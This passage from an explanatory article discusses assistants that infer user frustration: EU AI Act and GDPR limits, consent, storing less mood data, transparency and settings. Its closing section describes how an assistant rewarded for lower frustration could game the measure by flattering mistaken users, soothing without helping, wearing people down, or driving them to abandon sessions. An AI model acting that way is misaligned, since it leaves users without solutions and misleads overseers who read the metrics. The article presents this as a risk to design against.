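Some cases are unclear. The Act's introductory text lists anger and satisfaction among emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A system that estimated only tiredness from typing rhythm might fall outside the rules, although tiredness that amounts to an unwillingness to keep reading isn't obviously a physical state. Under the same text, detecting a raised voice counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. The time between two messages, which Bodigutla and colleagues gave their model, is also a borderline case because it is less detailed than a record of keystrokes.

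The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required organisations that use a permitted emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it by the time they first encounter it. The Act also classes such systems as high-risk, which adds duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027.

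### Consent, mood labels and settings

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can still apply to text analysis that falls outside the AI Act's definition. A label such as "frustrated" is personal data if a company can connect it to an identifiable user, even if the label is wrong. The company needs a legal basis for creating the label, can use it only for limited purposes, and may not keep it longer than necessary. Users can ask to see it.

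If the company relies on consent, people must be able to refuse freely and to withdraw as easily as they agreed. A sentence deep in the terms of service is unlikely to count as valid consent. Consent is especially doubtful at work, because employees may not feel able to refuse a tool their employer has chosen.

The simplest protection is to store less. An assistant can estimate frustration before a reply and discard the estimate when the session ends. If it needs to remember something, "asked for code without explanations" is more useful than "gets irritated easily", and the user can check whether it is true. A mood label can also appear where it does harm. KIberblick describes an example from the Model Spec in which a draft to a user's colleagues must not reveal the pregnancy she has told the model about. Similarly, an assistant drafting a project update shouldn't mention that the user was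 frustrated all afternoon.

An assistant can adapt without announcing it and still explain the change when asked. According to KIberblick's account of the Spec, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. If a user asks, "Why have your answers become so short?", the assistant should be able to say that it shortened them because the user seemed impatient, and offer to stop. This is difficult if a separate detector changed the instructions or switched the model, because the model writing the reply may have no record of the change.

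Settings avoid much of the problem because they do not require the assistant to infer the user's mood. ChatGPT lets users choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. But these settings apply whether the user is calm or frustrated, and they may be too broad for someone who wants short code but a full explanation. Separate controls for code and explanation would help, as would a "shorter" button under each reply, which would save a tired user from typing. Users should also be able to turn off comments about their mood without losing help in a crisis.

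A developer can also make replies shorter for everyone. On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for Free, Go and signed-out users but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Such a change avoids misjudging anyone's mood, but it still needs testing. In June 2025, after less than a week, OpenAI withdrew an update meant to improve the length of o4-mini's replies because its monitoring had detected more content flags.

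### Calm users or solved problems?

A company that measures frustration may start to reward its assistant for reducing it. The assistant could do this by solving more problems, but there are easier ways. It could agree with a mistaken user, soothe people without helping them, or wear them down until they stop correcting it. It could also improve its score by causing frustrated users to give up sooner, since people who leave send no more angry messages.

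Suppose a company tests two versions of an assistant on 1,000 sessions each:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 700 | 600 |
| Sessions with an angry message | 100 | 60 |

A dashboard that showed only anger would make version B look better, even though it left 100 more people without a solution. Asking users which version they liked might not reveal the problem either. Learners similarly preferred a tutor whose motivational messages didn't help them learn.

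Users' immediate preferences can conflict with quality in other ways. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings because it had observed that people preferred faster responses. It said it adjusts these times through experiments to balance quality and speed. A company that adapts its assistant to frustration needs a similar check, because a fast, short and friendly answer can please an impatient user and still be wrong. The passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

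The company should therefore judge an adaptation first by whether it helps the assistant solve more problems, for example by running the code or checking whether the customer contacts the company again about the same fault. It should count abandoned sessions as unsolved unless there is evidence that the user got what they needed. It should still measure frustration, because one assistant can be more unpleasant to use than another that solves just as many problems. But if angry messages become rarer while the share of solved problems falls, the company should reverse the change.
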